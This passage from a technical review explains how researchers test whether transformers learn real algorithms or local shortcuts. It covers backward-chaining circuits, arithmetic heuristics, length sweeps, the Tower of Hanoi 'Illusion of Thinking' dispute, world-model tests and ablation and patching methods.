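Xu and colleagues asked for only the first node, which left no later nodes for the lookup to predict. A small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch still learned the task only when arms had three nodes after the start. It failed abruptly at four, the length in the example above, so the lookup can't fully explain the failure.

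Arms with two nodes after the start allow a separate shortcut. In the arm 29, 12, 2, the node next to the target is also the first node after the start, so the model can return it without searching. On the path 29, 12, 6, 59, 2, the same rule gives 59 instead of 12. Xu and colleagues left the shorter arms out of their analysis for this reason.

Larger models handled only slightly longer arms. After additional training on a single arm length, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, an open model, could learn to find the first node with up to five nodes in each arm. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off, reached seven. These results use a generous criterion, in which a model passed a length if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

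Models trained on five-node arms could handle arms of up to eight nodes, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight nodes never did better than chance. On arms longer than those in training, most wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm, such as 6 instead of 12. The models had probably started tracing back from the target and stopped too early, so their search was partly successful, whereas a model that uses only the lookup has no way to choose an arm. When models could write out the backward steps, they learned to solve arms of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates.

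Changing the training target can also help models learn the backward search. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes transformers that learned it when trained to predict more than one token at a time.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Transformers can learn to trace a path backwards with ordinary next-token training on a different kind of graph. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network on random 16-node trees in which each node has at most two children. The network had to write the path from the root at the top of the tree to a goal at the end of a branch. On 15,000 new trees, it got 99.7% of paths entirely right.

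In one of their examples, the root is 10, the goal is 9, and the correct path is 10, 3, 1, 15, 9. To choose the first step, the network works backwards from the goal:

| Layer | What the attention head does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Combines the two ends of each connection at one position, and copies the goal, 9, to the last position |
| 2 | Finds the connection from 15 to 9 and writes 15 at the last position |
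| 3 | Finds the connection from 1 to 15 and writes 1 |
| 4 | Finds the connection from 3 to 1 and writes 3 |

Node 3 is a child of the root, so it is the next step. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a backward-chaining circuit. The first layer only prepares the connections, so the remaining five layers can climb at most five levels of the tree.

They tested this by replacing a head's output in one tree with its output in another. For layer 3, for example, the two trees had to share the node two levels above the goal but could otherwise differ. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should do no harm. The swap did almost no harm on paths of up to five connections, which is much stronger evidence than an attention map or a probe would provide.

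For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them in the last layers. For example, if the last position holds a path from B to the goal and a comma holds a path from A to B, joining them gives a path from A to the goal. Overwriting the stored partial paths had no effect when the full path had up to four connections, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that.

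The network can fall back on a simpler rule, which raises the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. A dead end can't lead to a distant goal. In the example tree, node 7 has the children 6 and 5, and 5 is a dead end, so a path to a distant goal would have to go through 6. The rule doesn't help choose between the root's children, 3 and 14, because both have children. It works best on long paths, because trees that contain them have fewer nodes where both branches continue.

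The experiments show that the model changes its method as paths get longer, from a single climb to several partial climbs and a guess based on dead ends. They do not show that this fallback causes failures. The model makes only a few errors overall, although they could be concentrated on the deepest trees.

The training data may explain why this network learned to search when networks on the path-star task did not. A route through a tree can have several branching points, some of them close to the goal, so the network trains on searches of many lengths. The star has only one branching point, always at the same distance from the goal. The simple lookup is also less useful in a tree, since a node may have two children. Xu and colleagues make a related point about other experiments, in which training on a mixture of short and long searches let small transformers search at least 15 steps ahead.

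### Many narrow rules about numbers

Pretrained language models can do small sums in one pass without using the school method or a memorised table of answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feedforward blocks in the second half of the network build up the answer, 158.

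A feedforward block consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in its input and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its response. Ignoring later processing, the combined effect on the score of a possible answer $r$ is roughly

$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_n h_n(a, b)\, v_n(r),$$

where $h_n(a,b)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to the numbers $a$ and $b$, and $v_n(r)$ is how much its vector favours $r$.

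One neuron in Llama-3-8B responds to subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, a particular remainder or a pattern of digits. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours numbers from 140 to 165, so that only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

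About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on a given operation. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable type of rule, then used ablation to test whether the model depends on the rules. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy far more.

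The rules together don't always produce the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that failed prompts had more matching neurons on average than successful ones, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The failures therefore depended on the particular numbers. Every prompt had four tokens, and every number fitted into one token, so the experiments didn't test the rules on longer numbers.

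Naganna and colleagues found that three Llama models each use a shared core of neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, word problems and Python code. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the performance, while removing them destroyed it. Llama-3-8B sometimes solved a problem in one format but failed the same problem in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of the multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

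The repairs may work simply because copying these neurons' activity copies the finished answer, since the successful run used the same numbers and these neurons help write the answer at the last position. The experiment shows that the neurons can deliver an answer in any of the three formats, but not that they reach it in the same way. When the researchers classified what each shared neuron responds to, only 31% of the neurons had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the sets usually overlapped a lot.

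### Can a collection of rules be an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues say these rules do not form an algorithm, because they are memorised, unordered and unreliable for some inputs, while an algorithm should work for every input. The school method of subtraction uses the same few instructions for 226 − 68 as for two fifty-digit numbers. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 does not help with larger answers, so a model would need new rules as the numbers grew.

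A collection of small rules can arguably still be an algorithm. Any whole number from 0 to 1,000 has a unique combination of remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13. A model could have 31 rules, one for each possible remainder, that each apply when the answer has that remainder and add a point to every number that shares it. For 226 − 68, the remainders of the answer are 4, 4 and 2, so only 158 gets three points. None of these rules could find the answer alone, and their order doesn't matter, but together they give the right answer to every subtraction with a result in this range. The neurons shared between formats give some support to calling a model's rules an algorithm, since they resemble a routine that different kinds of problem can use.

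Unlike this collection of rules, the one in Llama-3-8B is inexact and gets some small products wrong. But even the 31 perfect rules fail at 1,001, because it has the same remainders as 0, and extending them would take another divisor and more rules. The two answers therefore differ mainly over whether an algorithm has to work for numbers of any size. Under either answer, a fixed set of such rules covers a limited range. It is not known where that limit lies in real models, and models that read numbers one digit at a time may not use this method.

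## Length sweeps and other tests of behaviour

An experimenter can often tell a local rule from a structured computation without looking inside the network, by testing inputs on which the two should perform differently. The simplest such test is a length sweep. But accuracy falls with length under many mechanisms, so a sweep is informative only if the experimenter first predicts the curve each mechanism would produce.

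### Predicting the curves

Suppose a network has to name the square where a loop closes on a 4×4 grid, and the loops visit no other square twice. Four possible mechanisms would give these accuracies:

| Mechanism | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the second-to-last name | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess among the earlier squares | 100% | 33% | 14% | 7% |
| Keep a map, with a 1% chance of error at each move | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
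| Keep a perfect map | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two-hop loops barely distinguish these mechanisms. Four-hop loops are enough to distinguish copying and guessing from the maps, but telling the two maps apart takes longer loops or more trials. The imperfect map would have more than a one-in-three chance of making no errors in 25 trials at four hops.

The guessing row shows why each length needs its own chance level. An accuracy of 30% is slightly worse than guessing at four hops and far better than guessing at sixteen. Reporting only a model's best score can also raise the chance level. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests open models on the same problems in six text formats, with five possible answers per problem, and reports each model's score in its best format. A model that guessed would average 20% in every format, but with 100 questions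 per format its best score would typically be about 25%.

The test lengths should cover the training range and continue well beyond it. Scores inside the range show whether the network learned the task at all. Closely spaced lengths just past the limit show whether accuracy drops at once or declines gradually. If a network trained on up to 100 steps is tested at 100 and then not until 200, either pattern could produce the same two scores.

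Researchers also need to train several networks in each setting, with different random seeds, and plot a separate curve for each network. For example, the permutation networks fell into two clusters with different cutoffs, so an average over both wouldn't describe either one. Researchers can't retrain a commercial model with a new seed, and they rarely know its training lengths. They can only sample its answers repeatedly, which measures variation in one network's output.

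### Cutoffs, decays and dips

A sharp cutoff suggests the network has run out of something, such as layers, familiar positions or space to write its answer. It can also mean the network learned a method that works only at its training lengths. To tell these apart, an experimenter can change one limit at a time and see whether the cutoff moves with it. The permutation networks failed soon after their training length, which was evidence against depth as the main cause.

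A local rule produces a cutoff only if conflict inputs appear suddenly. In general, if a network gets every input right on which the local rule works, its accuracy at length $n$ is

$$A(n) = s(n) + \bigl(1 - s(n)\bigr)\,c(n),$$

where $s(n)$ is the share of inputs on which the rule gives the right answer and $c(n)$ is the accuracy on the rest. If the network has only the local rule, $c(n)$ is zero, apart from lucky guesses, and the curve simply follows $s(n)$. Copying on self-avoiding loops drops to zero at four hops because $s(n)$ does. If a third of the test walks at every length ended in a reversal, the same network would level off at 33%.

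A simpler possible cause of smooth decay is that small errors accumulate. If a network gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and can't recover from an error, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, this is about 90% over 10 steps and 37% over 100, and half of all attempts have failed by step 69. At 99.9% per step, half have failed by about step 690.

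When errors can cancel out, accuracy falls towards 50% instead of zero as sequences get longer. For example, a network that tracks whether a lamp is on and makes a mistake on 1% of pushes is right whenever it has made an even number of mistakes, so its accuracy after 100 pushes is about 57%.

A local rule can produce the same smooth decay. In the chained arithmetic problems that Lin and colleagues tested, the share without a subtracted variable was $0.75^{n-1}$, so the accuracy of a network that only added up the numbers would fall exponentially, as would that of a network that used the correct method but made small random errors. An experimenter can't tell the two apart from the decline alone.

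The position of the first error better distinguishes a local rule from a constant error rate. If the error rate is constant, a network that has made no mistake so far is as likely to make one at step 5 as at step 95. A local rule fails only at the steps where it conflicts with the right answer, and it fails there nearly every time.

A dip followed by a recovery, as in the sweep of the grid model, can mean that one mechanism fades before another takes over. The recovery may also happen because the task gets easier as the sequence continues. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that predict what a walker sees next in a room where many places look alike. Accuracy on new walks was low at first and passed 99.5% after the 30th observation. A network using a single method throughout would show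 this rise, because early observations fit many places and later ones narrow them down.

### Separating length from what comes with it

Longer inputs have more tokens, unfamiliar positions and often different contents, and any of these can cause a failure unrelated to a local rule.

Experimenters can control for unfamiliar positions by leaving out the position signal, or by randomising it in training so that training covers every value used in the test. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the transformers that failed just past their training lengths had no position signal, so unfamiliar signals can't explain their failure. The ones that kept working on longer sequences had rotary encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between tokens. Networks without a position signal may still estimate positions internally, because each token can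 attend only to the tokens before it, and these estimates could also fall outside the range seen in training.

An experimenter can test whether attention has spread over too many tokens by padding a short problem with irrelevant text until it is as long as a hard one. If accuracy drops as far as it does on problems with more steps, the extra steps are not the cause. The sparse strings in the flip-flop task served as the same test without increasing the total length. Padding also moves the relevant tokens to new positions, so it works best with randomised positions.

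The contents of the input often change with length as well. Longer random bit strings contain more 1s, and longer lists of random numbers from a fixed range have smaller gaps between neighbouring values. Tests can control for this by holding such a quantity constant, for example by testing parity on long strings with the same number of 1s as the short ones. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, every problem at the three easier levels is a rewritten version of one at the hardest level. The rewritten problem has the same number of variables and values, with the updates in the same places, so those features can't cause a difference between levels.

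A sequence with many steps can contain a short problem. If a program sets a variable to 2 near the end, earlier changes to that variable no longer matter. The benchmark therefore also measures *sensitivity*, the number of steps at which changing a variable could change the final result. Problems with higher sensitivity were harder, even for models that had learned the task at its training lengths. A sweep that plotted accuracy against only the number of updates would mix problems of very different effective lengths.

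### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Limits on output length were central to a dispute about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of such models collapses on puzzles beyond a certain size. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others, with up to 25 runs at each puzzle size.

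The best-known puzzle used by Shojaee and colleagues is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their token limits. Giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, either in this puzzle or in one about jumping checkers. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

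In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiments had measured output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens fits solutions for up to 12 disks. When asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models responded with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

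The limit doesn't explain failures at eight disks, where the 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, citing a replication in which one did. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that wrong moves typically appeared around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. A model that had only cut its answer short would have left an incomplete list of correct moves.

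Passing the program test shows that a model knows the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, but not that it can carry out 255 moves in order. A recursive solution is a standard textbook exercise that a model can write from memory, and Shojaee and colleagues had already supplied the method in some of their prompts.

Accumulating errors can explain much of the collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a gradual decline per move looks like a cliff when plotted against the number of disks:

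| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Nearly 0% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Nearly 0% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle 18.2% of the time, but its performance collapsed at nine disks. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, so that success rate implies an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At the same error rate, the model would solve nine disks about 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 runs. The drop therefore doesn't require any new kind of failure.

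Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that the collapse comes from random sampling over many moves. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its highest-scoring token, and it still collapsed, at eight disks. But the highest-scoring token can still be wrong, and such mistakes accumulate in the same way. The test also amounts to about one trial per size, because the puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks and repeated runs at temperature zero should be nearly identical.

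A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, however. If the first mistake came at move 40 on average, the error rate would be about one in 40, and the model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew. The same model also failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. With a constant error rate, single runs could easily differ that much by chance, but such a difference between averages over 25 runs would be harder to explain that way.

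Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) tested the output-limit explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks, so long answers were not the whole problem. However, errors still accumulate when the task is split. A model that completes ten moves correctly 95% of the time will get through the 26 ten-move requests needed for eight disks only about 26% of the time.

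When two copies of the model took turns, performance got worse, and problems began at four disks. In most of these trials the models made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. A test that checked only whether each move was legal would have missed these failures.

#### Crossing the river

In another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but the original experiments mistakenly included such cases and counted them as failures. The revised version leaves them out. Shojaee and colleagues point out that performance mostly collapsed at three pairs anyway, where the solution takes only 11 crossings.

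Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the puzzle, running each ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat that holds three, yet it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its success rate plotted against the number of pairs dips and then recovers because the boat is larger.

With a boat for four, a local rule solves the puzzle at any size. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across. Actors never leave their agents, so no crossing can break the safety rule. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. Success at that length shows that the model can sustain a long, repetitive answer, which counts against a general limit on output but isn't evidence of planning.

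#### Later tests of long execution

The two river results show that length alone is a poor measure of difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) lists properties that limit what a model can learn: the size of the action space, how locally each move changes the puzzle, and how solution length grows. Solution length grows exponentially with the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, with the square of the number of pieces in the checkers puzzle, and linearly in a block-stacking puzzle. Curves for different puzzles should therefore be compared by the number of moves, not the number of pieces.

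*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models from 2025 on nine puzzles. It attributes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi both to accumulating errors and to a limit on the models' capacity for state tracking. Accumulating errors can produce such a collapse even if the error rate per move stays constant, whereas a capacity limit should make individual moves less reliable once a puzzle passes a certain size.

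An experiment in *LEAD* (2026) can help to separate two possible causes of failure on long puzzles. Its prompts include the optimal strategy, so the model only has to carry it out. In one condition, the model works through the whole puzzle with all its earlier steps in the context. In the other, it is given only the current state and has to produce one move and the resulting state. If single moves are reliable in isolation but not in a long run, the accumulated text is probably interfering. If they are equally unreliable in both conditions, the model has trouble with the moves themselves.

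The models in Apple's experiments are several generations old, and the number of disks at which they failed doesn't predict where current models will fail. Newer models still have limits on state tracking. The four 2026 models in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* did no better than chance on long sequences at the benchmark's harder levels. They had to give only the final state, so the answer was short. But writing out the state after every update would take a very long chain of thought, and we can't tell from the scores whether the models lost track of the state or stopped writing it down.

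Nobody in the Apple dispute proposed a specific local rule and derived the errors it would cause. The collapse is therefore weak evidence that the models of 2025 relied on local rules, though it is good evidence that they were unreliable over long sequences.

### Combining length with conflict

A length sweep can test for a local rule directly if it includes both short and long inputs on which the rule gives the right answer, and others of each length on which it gives the wrong one. If accuracy depends on whether the rule is right at every length, that suggests the model is using the rule, whereas a dependence on length alone suggests accumulating errors, depth or one of the other limits. The accuracy of the arithmetic network trained on shuffled equations depended both on length and on whether the rule was right.

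Unlike this design, tests of *global consistency* don't require a guess about what the rule is. They check whether a model's answers to many related questions could all be true of the same world. For example, a network that has learned a street map should allow the same onward routes from an intersection regardless of the route taken to reach it.

### Valid turns on an impossible map

Predicting a legal next step can be very easy. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of Connect Four played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the board is full. A model that ignores the game and gives every column equal probability still predicts legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

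Their alternative rests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about finite-state systems. It implies that two different states always differ in some continuation that is possible from one and not from the other. The shortest such continuation may be many steps long, so a test of the next step alone can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this:

- *Compression* takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.
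- *Distinction* takes two sequences, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that separate them.

One score for distinction is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D|}{|B|},$$

where $B$ is the set of minimal continuations that are really possible after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and $D$ is the set that the model allows after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. The indifferent Connect Four model scores zero, because it allows everything everywhere. A second score, precision, is the share of the model's own minimal distinctions that are real.

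Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes. For start and destination pairs not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

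For detours, the experimenters sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, picked at random, and let the network continue.

| Routes in training | Valid next turns | Compression score | Valid routes with 1% detours | With 10% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
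| Random | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The first network seems to have failed almost every time a detour occurred. The sequences of shortest routes average about 41 tokens, which leaves roughly 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of these routes would have no detour at all, which is close to the network's 69% success rate. Such failures would be surprising if the network had learned the street map, because a legal detour always left a valid way to the destination.

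The network trained on random routes scored 0.99 on precision and 1.00 on recall in the distinction test, and nearly all of its routes stayed valid even when half its turns were replaced. Yet it failed the compression test half the time. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by its routes, and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors can't account for the network's map.

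The compression score is strict, however. A pair of sequences that reach the same state scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after one sequence but not the other. Vafa and colleagues treat a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another would count as a disagreement, though the difference would hardly affect the network's behaviour. This may partly explain why a network with such a poor compression score handles detours so well. Beckmann and colleagues found evidence that a Manhattan network uses an internal estimate of its position, and a network can do this even if its continuations are not fully consistent.

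Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in large language models on a seating puzzle with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness to detours in a language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers trained it on text about distances, directions and shortest routes in an invented city, with roads at every kilometre of a 100 km square. The model gave exactly the right route for 84% of pairs of places that it had never seen together. But when the researchers swapped one road for another in routes it had got right, it chose a valid road at the next step only 12% of the time. Changing the distance or direction of that step did less harm, and the model then chose a valid road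 59% and 44% of the time respectively.

A probe could estimate the model's position along its route with an average error of about 3 km. The estimates account for 99% of the variation in the coordinates, but with a road at every kilometre, they aren't precise enough to identify which road the model is on. The model may hold more precise information than the probe could extract. Still, it recovered better at places where training routes often turned, which suggests that it had learned familiar junctions better than the road network as a whole.

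### Accurate predictions and poor plans

Having a model plan a new route also tests whether it has learned a map or only how to make local predictions. Dedieu and colleagues used rooms with 300 positions but only four different observations, which can be thought of as floor colours, and one 4×4 patch appeared twice. A four-layer transformer trained on random walks predicted the next colour with 99% accuracy.

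The researchers then asked the transformer for a short path between two places that the walker had visited 300 moves apart. The walk between them was one solution, which they called the *fallback path*. The transformer found a shorter valid path in only about 30% of 200 problems, and those paths were on average 17 times as long as the shortest possible path.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transformer did not choose its moves. The experimenters generated 100 random walks, had the network predict what each would encounter, and looked for one that seemed to reach the target. Random walks rarely take a direct route, so even a network with a perfect map would have produced long paths this way. The transformer's 30% mostly reflects this poor planning method, and an LSTM using the same walks did about as well, at 32%.

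Dedieu and colleagues also built a version of the transformer that compresses its internal activity into a limited set of codes. They counted how often each code followed another, built a map from the counts, and gave it to an ordinary path-finding program. When they trained this version to predict only the next colour, it reached 98.9% accuracy, but its maps led to a better path in only 7% of problems. The maps had merged different places with identical neighbours, so they showed shortcuts that did not exist. When the researchers trained it to predict the next three colours, it reached 99.1% accuracy and found a better path in 99.6% of problems, almost always the shortest one.

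These two networks had the same planner and nearly the same accuracy at predicting the next colour, so the difference must come from their maps. The merged places looked the same one step ahead, but their surroundings differed enough over three steps for the network to learn to tell them apart.

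## Ablation, patching and probing across lengths

Two networks can give the same answers at every length tested and still compute them differently. To find out which computation a network uses, an experimenter has to change its internal activity and see what happens to the answer.

### Four ways to replace activity

Suppose a component, such as an attention head, produces the activation $h(x)$ on input $x$. Ablation and patching replace $h(x)$ with another value and let the rest of the network run as usual.

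| Operation | Replacement for $h(x)$ | What the network loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | Everything the component contributes, including what is the same for every input |
| Mean ablation | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} h(x_i)$, the average over $N$ reference inputs | Whatever varies between the reference inputs |
| Resample ablation | $h(x')$ for a random input $x'$ | The same, but it receives information about $x'$ instead |
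| Activation patching | $h(x')$ for a chosen input $x'$ | Only what differs between $x$ and $x'$ |

In the prompt "aa NORTH bb SOUTH", zero ablation of the vector at NORTH removes all information that a direction was there. Mean ablation removes which direction it was but keeps what direction tokens have in common. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats keeping this shared information as an advantage, because an experimenter can isolate one task while the network's general processing continues.

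Mean and resample ablation can give different results. Mean ablation averages the activity, while resample ablation averages the effects of many replacements (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). For example, suppose a lamp is on half the time, and a component outputs +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. The component's mean is 0, a value it never produces. Resampling only uses values the component does produce, but half of them correspond to the wrong state. A patch from an input with the lamp in the opposite state is always wrong, which could push accuracy towards 0% instead of the 50% expected from guessing.

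### What a patch can show

Patching works in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call *noising* and *denoising*. Noising inserts activity from a corrupted input into a run on the clean input. If the network then gives a wrong answer, it needed the original activity. Denoising inserts activity from the clean input into a run on the corrupted input. If the right answer returns, that activity was enough to restore it.

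A component can affect the answer when noised but not when denoised, or the reverse. Suppose a network must combine a walk's current position with a stored list of names to find a square. Noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted. The reverse happens when a network has two routes to the same answer. For example, on a two-hop loop, a copying rule and a map both give the right name. Denoising either route can restore the answer, but noising only one has no effect because the other still works.

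Denoising a late component can also restore an answer computed elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Patching the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects the head's output.

The normalised logit difference that Li and colleagues used on the permutation networks can make damage look like partial restoration. Suppose the right answer's logit is 4 above the wrong one's in the clean run and 4 below it in the corrupted run. A patch that puts the right answer 2 ahead scores 0.75, but a patch that damages the network so that all answers get the same logit still scores 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately. Real restoration raises the right answer's logit,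 whereas damage may only lower the wrong one's.

Normalised patching scores can mislead when an experiment compares lengths. A network is often less confident on long inputs, so the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs might be 8 on short inputs and 2 on long ones. A patch that shifts the logit difference by 1 would then score 0.125 on short inputs and 0.5 on long ones, even though the shift is the same. Raw logit differences should therefore accompany the normalised ones. Probabilities are worse for comparing lengths, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

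Patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested. A component that matters at four hops may be irrelevant at twelve, so patching must be repeated at each length.

### Removing each component at each length

An experimenter can test whether a network contains both a local rule and a structured computation by removing each suspected component separately and measuring accuracy on short inputs and on long conflict inputs. The table gives invented accuracies for two networks that make no errors when intact.

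| Component removed | Network A, short | Network A, long | Network B, short | Network B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected local component | 50% | 99% | 98% | 67% |
| Suspected structured component | 99% | 10% | 94% | 30% |

Network A has two separable mechanisms. Removing the local component harms only short inputs, and removing the structured one harms only long inputs.

Network B uses one mechanism for both short and long inputs, and it depends on both components at every step. Removing the "local" component lowers accuracy per step from 100% to 99%, and removing the "structured" one lowers it to 97%. The resulting errors make little difference over two steps but accumulate over 40.

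If removing a component harms long inputs more than short ones, that is weak evidence for a separate mechanism, because general damage could have the same effect. The most informative result in network A is that removing the local component harms short inputs and spares long ones, which general damage would be unlikely to do.

The pattern can be absent even if both mechanisms exist. The structured computation may solve short inputs on its own, so removing the local component might change nothing. Removing both components together can test for this. If the model still solves short inputs after either removal alone but fails after both, each mechanism is sufficient for those inputs.

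The two mechanisms might also share a component. In the grid model, the copying rule for two-hop loops and the map for longer ones may both use the Layer 1 heads that attend to the previous square. Removing those heads would then hurt performance at both lengths, and the result would look like network B's.

On conflict inputs, the logit difference can be more informative than accuracy. A copying head raises the score of the right name on a two-hop loop and of a wrong name on a four-hop loop, so removing it should lower the logit difference at two hops and raise it at four. Strain can change the size of an effect, but it doesn't easily explain why a component would help at one length and hurt at another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently reduce performance as a problem for judging circuits, the sets of components that produce a behaviour, but here such a head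 would be useful evidence of a shortcut.

The direction-token ablation on the foraging model covers only part of this design, because it erased information that both mechanisms might use. Repeating the length sweep with each suspected component removed would test whether the dip near 11 steps marks a change of mechanism. If it does, removing the local component should affect performance only below about 11 steps.

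### Separating damage from lost information

Zero ablation can make a component look important when it carries no information about the input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) explains how. If a component always outputs a value near 5, for example, later layers will depend on getting a 5, and a 0 will disrupt them. To avoid this, the paper replaces only the direction under test, $u$, with its average value:

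$$x' = x + P_u(\bar{x} - x).$$

Here $x$ is the original vector, $\bar{x}$ is the average vector, and $P_u$ picks out the part that lies along $u$.

Another option is *optimal ablation*, which replaces the activity with whatever constant harms performance least. If that constant still makes the answer wrong, the network needed information that varied between inputs. A simple safeguard is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, reruns its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

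Zero ablation still has uses. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, tried several forms of mean ablation and found that the effects often barely differed between groups of heads. It used zero ablation instead, but treated a large effect only as evidence that the network needs the heads when nothing replaces their output.

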